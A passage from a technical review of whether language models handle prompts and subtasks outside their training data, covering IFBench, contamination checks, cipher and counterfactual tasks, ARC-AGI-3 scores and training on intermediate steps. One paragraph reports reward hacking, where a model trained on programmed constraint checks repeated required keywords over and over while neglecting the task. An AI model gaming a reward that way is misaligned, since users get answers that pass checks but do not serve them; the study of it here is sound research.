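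Even so, it is surprising that one model lost 98% of untied comparisons to another when the two started out identical and each trained on at most 10,000 examples. Better answers in some groups' data can't explain this, because the model trained on each group's data was the oracle on that group's prompts and the opponent on every other group's. Near-copies of test prompts in the oracle's training data might explain it. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users tended to reuse templates, and one template appeared several times in the small sample they read by hand. They removed repeated prompts, but an oracle could still have trained on close variants of a test prompt from the same person. Some of the shift between places may also be a change of language, since one of the sampled prompts from Paris is in French despite the English filter.

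The study does not compare two models that were both tuned on random samples of WildChat, a comparison that would show how often a model loses when there is no shift. Seegmiller and Preum also relied on a single judge and do not report repeating the comparisons with the answers in the opposite order. Their models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than FLAN. The 14-billion-parameter model did no better against its oracle than the smaller ones did, but this range of sizes is too narrow to predict how the largest current models would behave.

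The conclusion that skill at following instructions does not transfer between groups of users is therefore too strong. The results do show that tuning data from the right users can produce answers that a judge prefers, even when the base model and the amount of data are the same. This matters to a developer who splits a task, because the prompts that a harness generates for its sub-calls may not resemble those of any group of human users.

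### Constraints that the standard test leaves out

For some instructions, a short program can check the answer without a judge, such as whether it has fewer than 200 words or mentions a given keyword three times. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) says such checks make evaluation scalable and reproducible. The best-known benchmark of this kind is IFEval, which has about 540 prompts and 25 types of constraint, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026).

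IFEval quickly became easy for models, and by mid-2025 even some with 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had learned IFEval's 25 constraints rather than the general skill of following instructions. This was plausible because some developers had used those constraints in training data. The technical report for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, for example, describes making training data by combining synthetic instructions with constraints from IFEval's list.

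Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench from 58 new types of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions or writing every $N$th word in French. They added one or two constraints to each of 300 unpublished WildChat prompts. Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the leading models, scored below 50% on IFBench.

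The researchers attribute the gap to overfitting: models had adapted too closely to the old constraints. But the researchers also chose IFBench's constraints to be challenging. Counting statements and questions while writing is harder than including a keyword, regardless of a model's training data, so the gap reflects both how unfamiliar the new constraints are and how difficult they are.

Another of their experiments separates the two. They trained copies of one model with reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that passed the programmed checks, and varied only the numbers in the constraints. For "at most $N$ sentences", one copy was trained with $N$ between 20 and 40, then tested with $N$ between 1 and 20. It consistently did worse than a second copy trained on the test range. A third copy, trained on a wider range that included the test range, did about as well as the second and often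 better. All three took the same test, so a harder test cannot explain the difference. The first copy was already familiar with the wording and the operation, and only the number was new.

Leaving the whole category of length constraints or keyword constraints out of training lowered IFEval scores most, while leaving out constraints on capital letters or format made almost no difference. Holding out a category is therefore a harder test for some categories than for others, depending on how much the model can learn from the remaining ones.

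Training on a broader set of constraints helped models follow new ones. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 more constraint types for training, none of them in IFBench. Training on these and IFEval's 25 types raised an earlier version of Tülu 3 from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained similarly reached about 56% on IFBench. When the constraint came in a later message that asked for a rewrite, the best scores were above 70%. Their trained models outscored most leading systems of mid-2025, but not OpenAI's o3.

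Answer quality fell as constraint-following improved, because the reward covered the constraints but not the task. When given a question about a flower shop's profits and a list of required keywords, one model repeated the keywords over and over. Tülu's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Adding a second reward for overall quality raised that score to 31.6 but lowered the IFBench score to 30%.

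### Checking whether training covered a prompt

A developer who wants to know about one particular prompt can't retrain the model without similar prompts to see what happens. The cheapest alternative is to ask how predictable the prompt is to the model. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\right),$$

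where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each token after reading those before it. Averaging over tokens removes the bias against long texts that raw probability has. A low perplexity means that the model finds the wording predictable.

Low perplexity on an instruction doesn't mean that the model can follow it. "Every fifth word of your answer must be in French" is ordinary English, and its perplexity could be low even if training never included such a request. Conversely, a request to copy out a random serial number has high perplexity, although copying is a familiar operation. Perplexity also reflects all stages of training combined. Seegmiller and Preum found that it barely distinguished their shifted prompts from random samples, and that prompts from a different user group had slightly lower perplexity than random ones. They suspect that pretraining had made all of the prompts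 fairly predictable.

Searching the training data is more direct. The standard method looks for $n$-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens) that appear in both the training data and the test prompts. *Self-play with Execution Feedback* (2024) used it to confirm that its models' training sets did not overlap with IFEval's test prompts. Anyone can run this search if the developer has published the training corpus, as the Allen Institute for AI has for its OLMo models. For most commercial models, only the developer has the data needed to run it.

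A match shows that the wording occurred, but not that a good response came with it. Finding no match shows less, because n-gram searches can miss text with the same meaning in different words, as Seegmiller and Preum note. For example, synthetic data built from IFEval's list of constraints could consist entirely of new sentences, so a search for IFEval's prompts would find nothing even if the model trained on all 25 constraints thousands of times. Finding that overlap would require searching by type of task, which means deciding what counts as the same type.

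A third approach looks inside the model and predicts whether its answer will be correct. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested several ways of doing this, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One of their tasks gives a price and asks whether it lies between two bounds. A sensible procedure compares the price with each bound and answers yes if it passes both comparisons. Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model is using such a procedure:

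1. Researchers write down the procedure and locate the part of the network that holds each intermediate result, such as "above the lower bound".
2. They run the model on the new prompt and record that part of its internal state.
3. They copy the recorded state into runs on other prompts that the model is known to answer correctly.
4. If the answers change as the procedure predicts, the model probably computed the intermediate result properly, and its answer to the new prompt is more likely to be right.

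The usual alternative is the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. Huang and colleagues scored both methods by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows three of their tests, with results for ordinary prompts before the arrow and altered prompts after it. In the names task, the model completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

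| Task and alteration | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, with a different currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Names, from a different language | 98% → 83% | 0.94 → 0.77 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| MMLU, with distracting text added | 65% → 55% | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.79 → 0.81 |

Confidence became much less informative on the altered prompts for prices and names, where developers most need a warning. Simulation still worked well on those prompts, but its advantage on MMLU was small. Exam questions in law and algebra share little beyond the multiple-choice format, so the researchers had only a partial procedure to check. The method also requires access to the network's internals and prompts with known correct answers.

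Whether a model answers a prompt correctly is also a separate question from whether its training data covered that prompt. Huang and colleagues filled their ordinary prompts with values they took to be frequent in pretraining data, and they chose alterations that noticeably lowered the model's accuracy, so their "out-of-distribution" prompts are partly defined by the model's failures. A high rating doesn't show that a prompt was in-distribution either, because a model that has learned a general procedure may apply it correctly to inputs that training never covered.

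## Whether a simple step is also a familiar one

A subtask can be simple, in the sense that it takes few operations or that a person finds it easy, without being common in the training data. Picking the first letter of a word is both simple and common. It takes one operation, a child can do it, and anyone who explains an acronym or writes an alphabet book provides an example. Picking the seventeenth letter is just as simple to state, and a person can find by counting that the seventeenth letter of "counterrevolutionary" is "n". But few English words have seventeen letters, and people rarely have a reason to ask for the seventeenth.

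A task can also be familiar without being easy, or easy without being short. The first fifty digits of pi appear on many web pages, but most people can't recite them. A board game may be easy to learn and still take a hundred moves to finish. Testing the premise that simple subtasks are familiar therefore requires tasks that are short and easy but rare.

### Simple tasks that GPT-4 usually got wrong

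In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked for such tasks. They reasoned that a model trained mainly to predict the next word of internet text should do better on tasks with many examples in that text than on rarer versions that take no more work. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on common and rare versions of the same tasks. The table shows some of GPT-4's results.

| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
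|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join one letter from each word | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Apply a formula to a number | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while the rare one has no particular use.

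In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns "How are you?" into "Ipx bsf zpv?". McCoy and colleagues told the models which shift to use, gave them one example and had them decode 100 sentences from a news service. GPT-4 decoded 82% with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2, which does not seem inherently harder than both of the others.

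GPT-4's accuracy fits better with how often each shift appears in web text. In C4, a large collection of such text, the three most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13. A shift of 1 is the obvious choice for explaining the idea, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 got at least half of the sentences right with each of these shifts and less than 3% with any other. However, it did better with 1 and 3 than with 13, which is by far the most common shift in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may differ from C4.

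The sorting result is weaker evidence because most people also find reverse alphabetical order harder, having learned the alphabet in one direction. McCoy and colleagues also tested number sorting, which is a useful comparison. References to ascending and descending order are about equally common in C4, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending. But people find counting down easier than reciting the alphabet backwards, so this comparison doesn't fully separate frequency from difficulty.

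The acronym test is closest to the task of joining the third letters in the sentence about herons. The correct answers were the same English words in both versions, so unusual answers don't explain why GPT-4 failed on second letters. GPT-4 also knew how to spell, since it correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 words in a separate test. The scoring exaggerates the gap because one wrong letter makes the whole answer wrong. If errors on the seven letters were independent, 76% and 3% accuracy on whole answers would correspond to about 96% and 61% per letter, and 61% is still poor for an operation that a child can do.

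### A familiar operation with an unlikely answer

How often text illustrates a task is only one of the frequencies that matter. GPT-4 decoded 51% of sentences with a shift of 13 when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but 13% when it was a scramble of words. The operation was the same both times. McCoy and colleagues explain this using Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\; P(\text{output}).$$

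A coded message has only one correct decoding. The first factor on the right should therefore be zero for every other sentence, and a sentence's general probability shouldn't matter. But a real model estimates the first factor imperfectly, so several sentences remain possible, and the second factor makes the more ordinary ones more likely. For example, when GPT-4 was given a message with a shift of 12 that decodes to "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

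The probability of the input mattered less. When GPT-4 had to encode sentences by shifting each letter 13 places, it got 21% of ordinary sentences right and 11% of improbable ones.

This is a problem for decomposition, because intermediate results are often unlike ordinary text. For example, a planner could replace the rare cipher, a shift back by 2, with two rounds of a common one, a shift back by 1. The output of the first round would still be in code, and a half-decoded sentence is even less probable than a scramble of English words. The answer to the task about herons, "vrroeon", is also an improbable string, although a model is less likely to drift towards a real word when it copies out one letter at a time.

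McCoy and colleagues claim that rare tasks are harder for language models, not impossible. They asked the models for direct answers, and they acknowledge that letting a model reason step by step can raise accuracy substantially. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), they repeated four of the tasks with OpenAI's o1, a model trained specifically to reason. On many of the tests o1 did much better than earlier models. It was still more accurate when the correct answer was probable text, though the difference was smaller than for earlier models.

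### Familiar tasks under changed rules

A step can also be unfamiliar because one rule of a common task has changed. Wu and colleagues studied such cases in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). In one of them, the model had to work out what a Python program would do if Python counted the positions in a list from 1 rather than 0. Item 1 of the list 10, 20, 30 is 20 in real Python and 10 in the altered version. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) describes the design as a function,

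$$y = f_w(x),$$

where $f$ is the task, $x$ is the input and $w$ is the set of assumptions under which the answer $y$ is correct. Wu and colleagues changed $w$ and kept the task. They did this for 11 tasks, using GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2.

The models did substantially worse under the changed assumptions, whether or not they reasoned step by step. Wu and colleagues checked separately whether the models had understood the new rule. GPT-4 usually had, so misunderstanding doesn't explain most of its lost accuracy. The models still did better than chance in most cases, which suggests they had learned something more general than the usual version of the task.

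Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, tested newer models with even simpler changes. They gave each model the same input under a standard and a non-standard instruction:

- For multiple-choice questions, the non-standard instruction asked for an incorrect option.
- For positive and negative texts, it asked for the opposite sentiment.
- For arithmetic word problems, it asked for twice the answer.

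This is concept shift relative to the standard task, because the text and the options stay the same but the correct response changes. It is also about as easy as concept shift can be, since anyone who can label a film review as positive can say "negative" instead.

To separate disobedience from ignorance, Farajidizaji and Raina considered only the questions that a model answered correctly under the standard instruction. Their failure rate is the share of these for which the model gave the same answer again under the non-standard one:

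$$\text{IFFR} = P(\hat{y}^{\,\text{ns}} = y \mid \hat{y}^{\,\text{s}} = y).$$

Here $y$ is the standard correct answer, and $\hat{y}^{\,\text{s}}$ and $\hat{y}^{\,\text{ns}}$ are the model's answers under the standard and non-standard instructions. The tests covered five sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of instruction-tuned models, on nine datasets. The table gives the failure rates for four of the datasets, averaged over three wordings of each instruction.

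| Parameters | Reading comprehension | Film reviews | Financial news | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 96% | 94% | 98% | 61% |
| 2 billion | 98% | 84% | 94% | 22% |
| 4 billion | 81% | 37% | 33% | 20% |
| 9 billion | 25% | 50% | 57% | 5% |
| 27 billion | 4% | 9% | 2% | 18% |

When told not to give the correct answer, the 2-billion-parameter model still gave it 98% of the time, carrying on with the usual task as if the instruction had not changed. Choosing among the four options at random would have produced the correct answer only 25% of the time, so confusion alone does not explain how the smallest models responded to the new instruction.

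The largest model mostly complied, except on MultiArith, where it solved 97% of the problems under the standard instruction but failed to double about one in six of those answers. The failure rates for small models on this dataset are unreliable because they are based on very few problems. The 2-billion-parameter model's rate, for example, covers only the roughly 11 problems out of 180 that it solved under the standard instruction.

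The 9-billion-parameter model averaged 57% on financial news, but its results varied widely across three wordings, all of which asked for the opposite label in plain English. The average and the reported standard deviation imply that it failed less than 7% of the time with one wording and more than 60% with each of the other two. A developer who tried only the best wording would have concluded that the model could do the step reliably.

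Farajidizaji and Raina did not let the models reason before answering. For the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, they looked only at the first token, so the model had to find the usual answer and change it without writing out any steps. Some of the failures may therefore come from doing two operations at once rather than from ignoring the instruction.

Decomposition would help here, because a harness could ask for the ordinary sentiment and reverse the label in code. The smallest model labelled 93% of the financial texts correctly under the standard instruction, so this method would produce the correct opposite label 93% of the time, compared with about 5% when the model was asked for the opposite directly. The gain comes from replacing an unusual step with a common one, which requires someone to notice that the original step was unusual.

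### Unfamiliar games that people can solve

Recent results on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 are strong evidence against concluding from these failures that language models can do little outside their training distribution, even on easy tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs tests of machine intelligence, describes the benchmark as a set of small games on a grid of coloured cells. The player receives no instructions and has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning.

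The foundation designed the games to be unfamiliar. They contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and their designers tried to avoid similarities with existing video games. The games also had to differ from one another. As a rough test, the designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. The 100% therefore reflects how the games were selected, not what an average player would score. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier, so the games are more demanding than a single subtask and success on them is more impressive.

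The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If people need $h$ actions to complete a level and the model needs $a$, the model's score for the level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\; \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

A model that takes 100 actions where people take 10 would score 1% for the level. In practice, the foundation stops a run at five times the number of actions people take, so a completed level scores at least about 4%. Later levels count for more, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

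When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Since each completed level earns at least 4%, the model completed at most about an eighth of the levels, by weight. On July 24, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes of its own choosing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports 99.9% on a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories.

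Astra played the same games for both scores, so the 37-point difference can't be due to how familiar the games were. On the Standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. On the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. Much of the trouble Astra seemed to have with unfamiliar games apparently came from losing track of earlier work.

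A similar problem affected GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that scored 7.8% on the official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score partly to a harness that did not retain the model's reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score with OpenAI's settings as 38.3%. That is nearly five times 7.8%, not the tripling in OpenAI's title, so the two figures may come from different games or baselines.

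Supplying a strategy can make an even larger difference. In a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built for such games, so it could carry out the moves once it had suitable guidance. In another game it scored 0.0% with and without the harness, which shows that guidance that works in one unfamiliar game may not help in another.

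### Wider generalisation or wider training data

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 could have risen because newer models generalise better, or because developers trained them on more games of this kind. Either would help with simple steps, but they affect the argument about decomposition differently. If the models generalise better, it matters less whether each step is in-distribution, and splitting a task is useful mainly because small steps are easier. If the scores rose because of broader training data, familiarity matters as much as before, and models could still fail at an equally easy task that developers left out, as they did at joining second letters.

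The foundation explains how training could produce such a rise. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions with a program, then train on the successful reasoning. With millions of these puzzles, the training data covers the possible tasks so densely that a new test puzzle is always close to a training example. The foundation believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two earlier benchmarks of coloured grids. Its evidence is a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to the colours that ARC puzzles use, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The trace suggests that the training data contained ARC puzzles, but it does not show how much they improved the score.

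For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation designed the private games to differ from the 25 public ones. A model can't do well by memorising the public games, but it could still have trained on thousands of invented games in the same format. The foundation aims to report results only for systems that nobody has prepared for the benchmark, but testers who reach a model through its public interface can't inspect its training data.

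The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a dispute over whether better reasoning or familiarity explains the rise from 7.8% to 30.2% that came with Claude Opus 5. The foundation credited stronger logical reasoning. Anthropic had not explained the gain, and it developed the model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzle games, and found a much smaller improvement over Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on data specific to the genre.

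Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the weak result on one unusual game could be an isolated regression. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games, though it scored far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. If both explanations were partly true, we would expect a large gain on the public format and a smaller one on a private format. The difference could also mean that Witness requires different skills or that its scores are harder to raise, so the two gains can't be compared directly.

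Astra also seems to have worked out the rules of each game rather than recalled them. It tracked objects and rules in a compact notation that it made up while playing, and with the Provider Adapter it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But a model could have learned the habit of writing such notes from thousands of similar games. Its method of finding the rules would then be familiar, even if the rules themselves were new.

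The two explanations may also stop being distinct if training is varied enough. Training on many invented games might teach a model to explore games unlike any of them, much as training on a wide range of functions helped Goddard and colleagues' small models generalize to functions outside that range. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model, one without any interactive puzzle games in its data, and comparing them on new games. Pyatkin and colleagues could separate familiarity from difficulty because they controlled the training data in this way. Only Anthropic and OpenAI could do the same for Opus 5 and Astra.

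## How training on intermediate steps changes what counts as new

Researchers who train a small model from scratch know exactly what its training data contains, so they can test the main argument for decomposition, which is that training can cover every step of a task without covering the task itself.

### Few kinds of step, many tasks

Suppose a task is a chain of $n$ steps, and each step is one of $k$ operations. There are $k^n$ such tasks but only $k$ kinds of step. With ten operations and five steps, there are 100,000 tasks. A hundred of these, chosen at random, will almost certainly include every operation at every step, though they are only 0.1% of the tasks.

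Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, turn this counting argument into a theorem. The chance that $N$ random training tasks all lack a particular operation at a particular point is $(1-1/k)^N$, which is at most $e^{-N/k}$. There are $kn$ pairs of operation and point, so the chance that training misses at least one of them is at most

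$$kn\,e^{-N/k}.$$

Training on $N = k\ln(100kn)$ tasks brings this down to 1%, which takes about 85 tasks for ten operations in chains of five. An idealised learner with unlimited examples of each training task can then correctly infer a new task from a moderate number of worked examples at least 98% of the time. The theorem assumes that the examples are enough to tell the operations apart.

In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues, 2023), models received a string of six symbols and a list of five operations to apply in order. Each operation replaced the symbols, rearranged them or left them alone. With five choices at each point, there were $5^5 = 3{,}125$ combinations. Models trained on every intermediate string needed only about 100 combinations to handle all the others. Models trained on the final string alone still failed on new combinations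 of replacements after training on 2,000 of the 3,125.

The combinations left out of training are new as whole tasks, so the error bound from Zhao and colleagues is uninformative for them. But the individual steps are about as common in the new combinations as in training. A model that writes out its steps can benefit from this, but one that has to answer at once effectively faces a single step with 3,125 versions, so the counting argument doesn't apply to it.

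Abedsoltan and colleagues found the same contrast on parity problems, in which a model must determine whether the secret bits in a string contain an odd or even number of ones. It has to infer which bits are secret from worked examples in its prompt. With seven secret bits in a string of 15, there are 6,435 possible tasks. A model trained on 122 of them to write down the running result after each secret bit scored above 95% on the rest. In a smaller version with 45 tasks, models that gave only the final answer stayed close to chance on new tasks, however many tasks they had trained on.

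The researchers also trained a simple classifier to identify, from the model's internal state, which secret bit the model was using at each step. It was right 91% to 100% of the time, which suggests the model was selecting one operation per step.

### Familiar operations at an unfamiliar point

A small training set is enough only if it includes each operation at each point in the chain. Abedsoltan and colleagues tested this with three secret bits in a string of ten. In one experiment, they removed every training task that used both bit 4 and bit 6. The model still scored 96.2% on those tasks, because other training tasks had used each bit without the other.

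In another experiment, the researchers removed from training every task in which bit 5 was the second secret bit. Accuracy on those tasks was 45.6%, no better than guessing. If the secret bits are always in ascending order, as in the paper's examples, 100 of the 120 possible tasks remained for training. Some of these still had bit 5 as the first or third secret bit. The model had not learned a general "include this bit" operation that it could use at any step.

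Ramesh and colleagues found that when each operation had a fixed place in the training chains, models failed on some combinations that put operations elsewhere. Training on more varied orders helped. If language models behave the same way, training a model to translate a sentence into French as the first step of a task may not fully prepare it to translate one as the fourth.

Chains of translations require more training data than the counting argument predicts. Abedsoltan and colleagues had models translate a word through a series of languages, for example from "butterfly" to "papillon" to "schmetterling". Training on a few hundred chains was enough for the models to handle about a million possible ones. However, the number of training chains required grew in proportion to the length of the chain, whereas the theorem predicts that it grows only with the logarithm of the length. The researchers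 suggest that errors accumulate in longer chains, so each step has to be more accurate.

### Connecting facts that never appear together

Intermediate steps can also connect facts that occur in different places in the training data. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but pages on countries don't usually describe the capital's climate. A model that first writes that the capital is Paris can use two connections that are common in its training data.

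In terms of probability, suppose that $A$ affects $C$ only through $B$. Then

$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A).$$

For instance, if $A$ makes $B$ 90% likely, and the probability of $C$ is 0.8 with $B$ and 0.1 without it, then we can calculate the probability of $C$ given $A$ as $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.73$ without having observed $A$ and $C$ together.

Prystawski and colleagues prove that this helps an idealised model that has trained only on neighbouring pairs in a chain of variables. The model's estimate for a neighbouring pair is a mixture of the true probability and a uniform guess. For a distant pair it can only guess. If an estimate made by chaining neighbours keeps a weight $\lambda$ on the true probability, then

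$$\text{squared bias}_{\text{chained}} = (1-\lambda)^2 \times \text{squared bias}_{\text{direct}}.$$

Chaining therefore always reduces the bias, but by less as the chain gets longer. If each link keeps 90% of the weight on the truth, the squared bias is about 4% of a direct guess's with two links and about 42% with ten.

To test the idea, the researchers trained models with about 33 million parameters on lists of variables and their values. The values came from networks of 100 variables, some of which influenced others, and each list covered a small cluster of neighbours. Some strongly related pairs never appeared in the same list. The models then had to estimate the probability of one variable's value in such a pair given the other's.

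Estimates were clearly more accurate when a model first wrote down the values of some other variables. It did about as well when it chose these variables itself as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones. Writing down irrelevant variables did not help, so the gain did not come simply from writing more text before answering.

Intermediate steps helped only with the right training data. When each list contained nearly all the variables, writing out the steps made little difference. When the lists grouped variables that had little influence on each other, the model did not learn connections it could chain together. For strongly related pairs that had appeared together in the local lists, direct estimates were already almost perfect.

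With local lists and intermediate steps, a model needed about 200 million training tokens to match the accuracy that direct answers reached after about 650 million, even though the training data for the direct answers included the test pairs. However, the stepwise estimates were averages over ten runs. With only one or two runs, they were worse than direct estimates because the intermediate values varied between runs.

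### What a model can't learn from answers alone

Parity is also hard to learn when nothing about the data changes between training and test. Suppose the answer is the parity of 16 secret bits in a string of 32, and their positions stay the same throughout training. There are about 600 million possible sets of 16 positions. A learner that has found 15 of the right positions and has one wrong will still be right exactly half the time, so its accuracy gives no sign that it is close.

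Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) add the intermediate results to the training data in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*. They pair up the secret bits and record 1 for each pair with an odd number of ones and 0 for any other pair. They then combine these results in pairs the same way until only one is left. If the secret bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the first pair gives 1 and the second gives 0, and these combine to give 1, so the number of ones is odd. Sixteen secret bits require 15 such steps, and each step depends on only two earlier values.

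They prove that a simple recurrent network, an older kind of language model, can learn the task from these steps to any desired accuracy. The number of training updates needed grows only polynomially with the length of the string. As in Tong and colleagues' analysis, the error rate of the answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the steps, so if each of 15 steps fails 0.1% of the time, the answer is wrong at most 1.5% of the time.

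Without the intermediate results, the network does hardly better than guessing unless the number of updates grows exponentially. This result applies to full gradient descent, in which every update uses all the data. Wies and colleagues note that a network trained on random samples can learn parities efficiently if it starts from specially chosen weights. But their experiment suggests that the difficulty also arises in practice. A Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, had not learned the 32-bit task from answers alone after more than two million updates, but it learned the task easily when training included the steps.

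The positive result extends to every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, because each one breaks down into simple logical operations. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these problems are impossible to learn efficiently from answers alone.

These results, like the theorem from Yang and colleagues, concern learning within one distribution, not distribution shift. They also require someone to supply correct intermediate results, which for parity means already knowing which bits matter.

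### Familiar tasks at new sizes

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, tested whether training on steps helps when the test problems differ in size from the training problems. They used three tasks:

- **Longest increasing subsequence.** Given a list of numbers, the model finds the length of the longest selection, in order, in which each number is larger than the one before. For 48, 49, 26, 47 the answer is 2. The worked solution records the longest selection ending at each number (1, 2, 1, 2) and the best length so far.
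- **Path counting.** Given a row of open and blocked positions, the model counts the ways to reach the end in moves of one, two or three.
- **Equation restoration.** The model works out linear equations from data and applies them. If 1 cheetah goes with 6 condors and 3 cheetahs go with 12, the number of condors is three times the number of cheetahs plus three, so 5 cheetahs go with 18 condors.

In the subsequence task, the training lists had 4 or 16 numbers and the test lists had 10. In the path-counting task, the training rows had 20 or 40 positions and the test rows had 30. In two versions of the equation task, the researchers changed the number of variables and equations. Judging by the versions' names, training seems to have used two variables and one equation, while the tests used four variables with either three equations or one.

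| Task | Answers only: training sizes | Answers only: new sizes | Full steps: training sizes | Full steps: new sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path counting | 83% | 21% | 100% | 81% |
| Longest increasing subsequence | 97% | 14% | 99.5% | 75% |
| Equations, version 21-43 | 39% | 2% | 100% | 95.9% |
| Equations, version 21-41 | 49% | 12.6% | 95% | 90.5% |

On path counting and subsequences, models trained on ten million examples with answers alone were nearly perfect at the training sizes but got only about 30% right at new ones. Models trained on full solutions scored 55% to 75% at new sizes with far fewer examples, between 1,000 and 10,000.

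When Wang and colleagues kept only a random 30% or 50% of the solution steps, accuracy at new sizes fell. This is likely because later steps need the results of the missing ones, so the model has to do several operations at once.

On the equation task, models also did better at new sizes when their training solutions restated the relevant variables and equations before each calculation. They scored about 95% with this repetition, but without it they scored 12.6% on one version and 55.8% on the other. Models trained without the repetition also did much worse at the training sizes, so part of the benefit was that repetition made the task easier to learn.

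The equation results are less useful for comparing the two kinds of training under a shift, since models trained on answers alone had barely learned the task. The small drop for models trained on full steps is more informative because it suggests that they could apply the same procedure to larger problems.

For the other two tasks, the test sizes lie between the training sizes. A worked solution for 16 numbers begins with the calculations needed for a list of 10, so training covered every step of the test, in the same order. A list of 20 would require a seventeenth step, which training never included. The results therefore show that models can handle sizes between those in training, but not that they can handle larger ones.

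The model's accuracy of only 75% on lists of 10 is also surprising, because it got 99.5% of problems right at the training sizes. It must nearly always have completed the first ten steps correctly on lists of 16, so the failures on lists of 10 are unlikely to come from the operations themselves. The layout may have been the problem, because the distance between the list and its solution had changed and the model had to stop at a step where it had never stopped before.

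Wang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why steps help. It bounds the shift between training and test by the share of test solutions that appear in full at the start of a longer training solution. But this share is tiny. If each number can take 50 values, there are about $10^{17}$ possible lists of 10 numbers, so even ten million training lists would cover at most one in ten billion. The theorem therefore guarantees almost no reduction in the shift. The counting argument explains the benefit better because it requires only that individual steps recur.

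### How far this applies to general models

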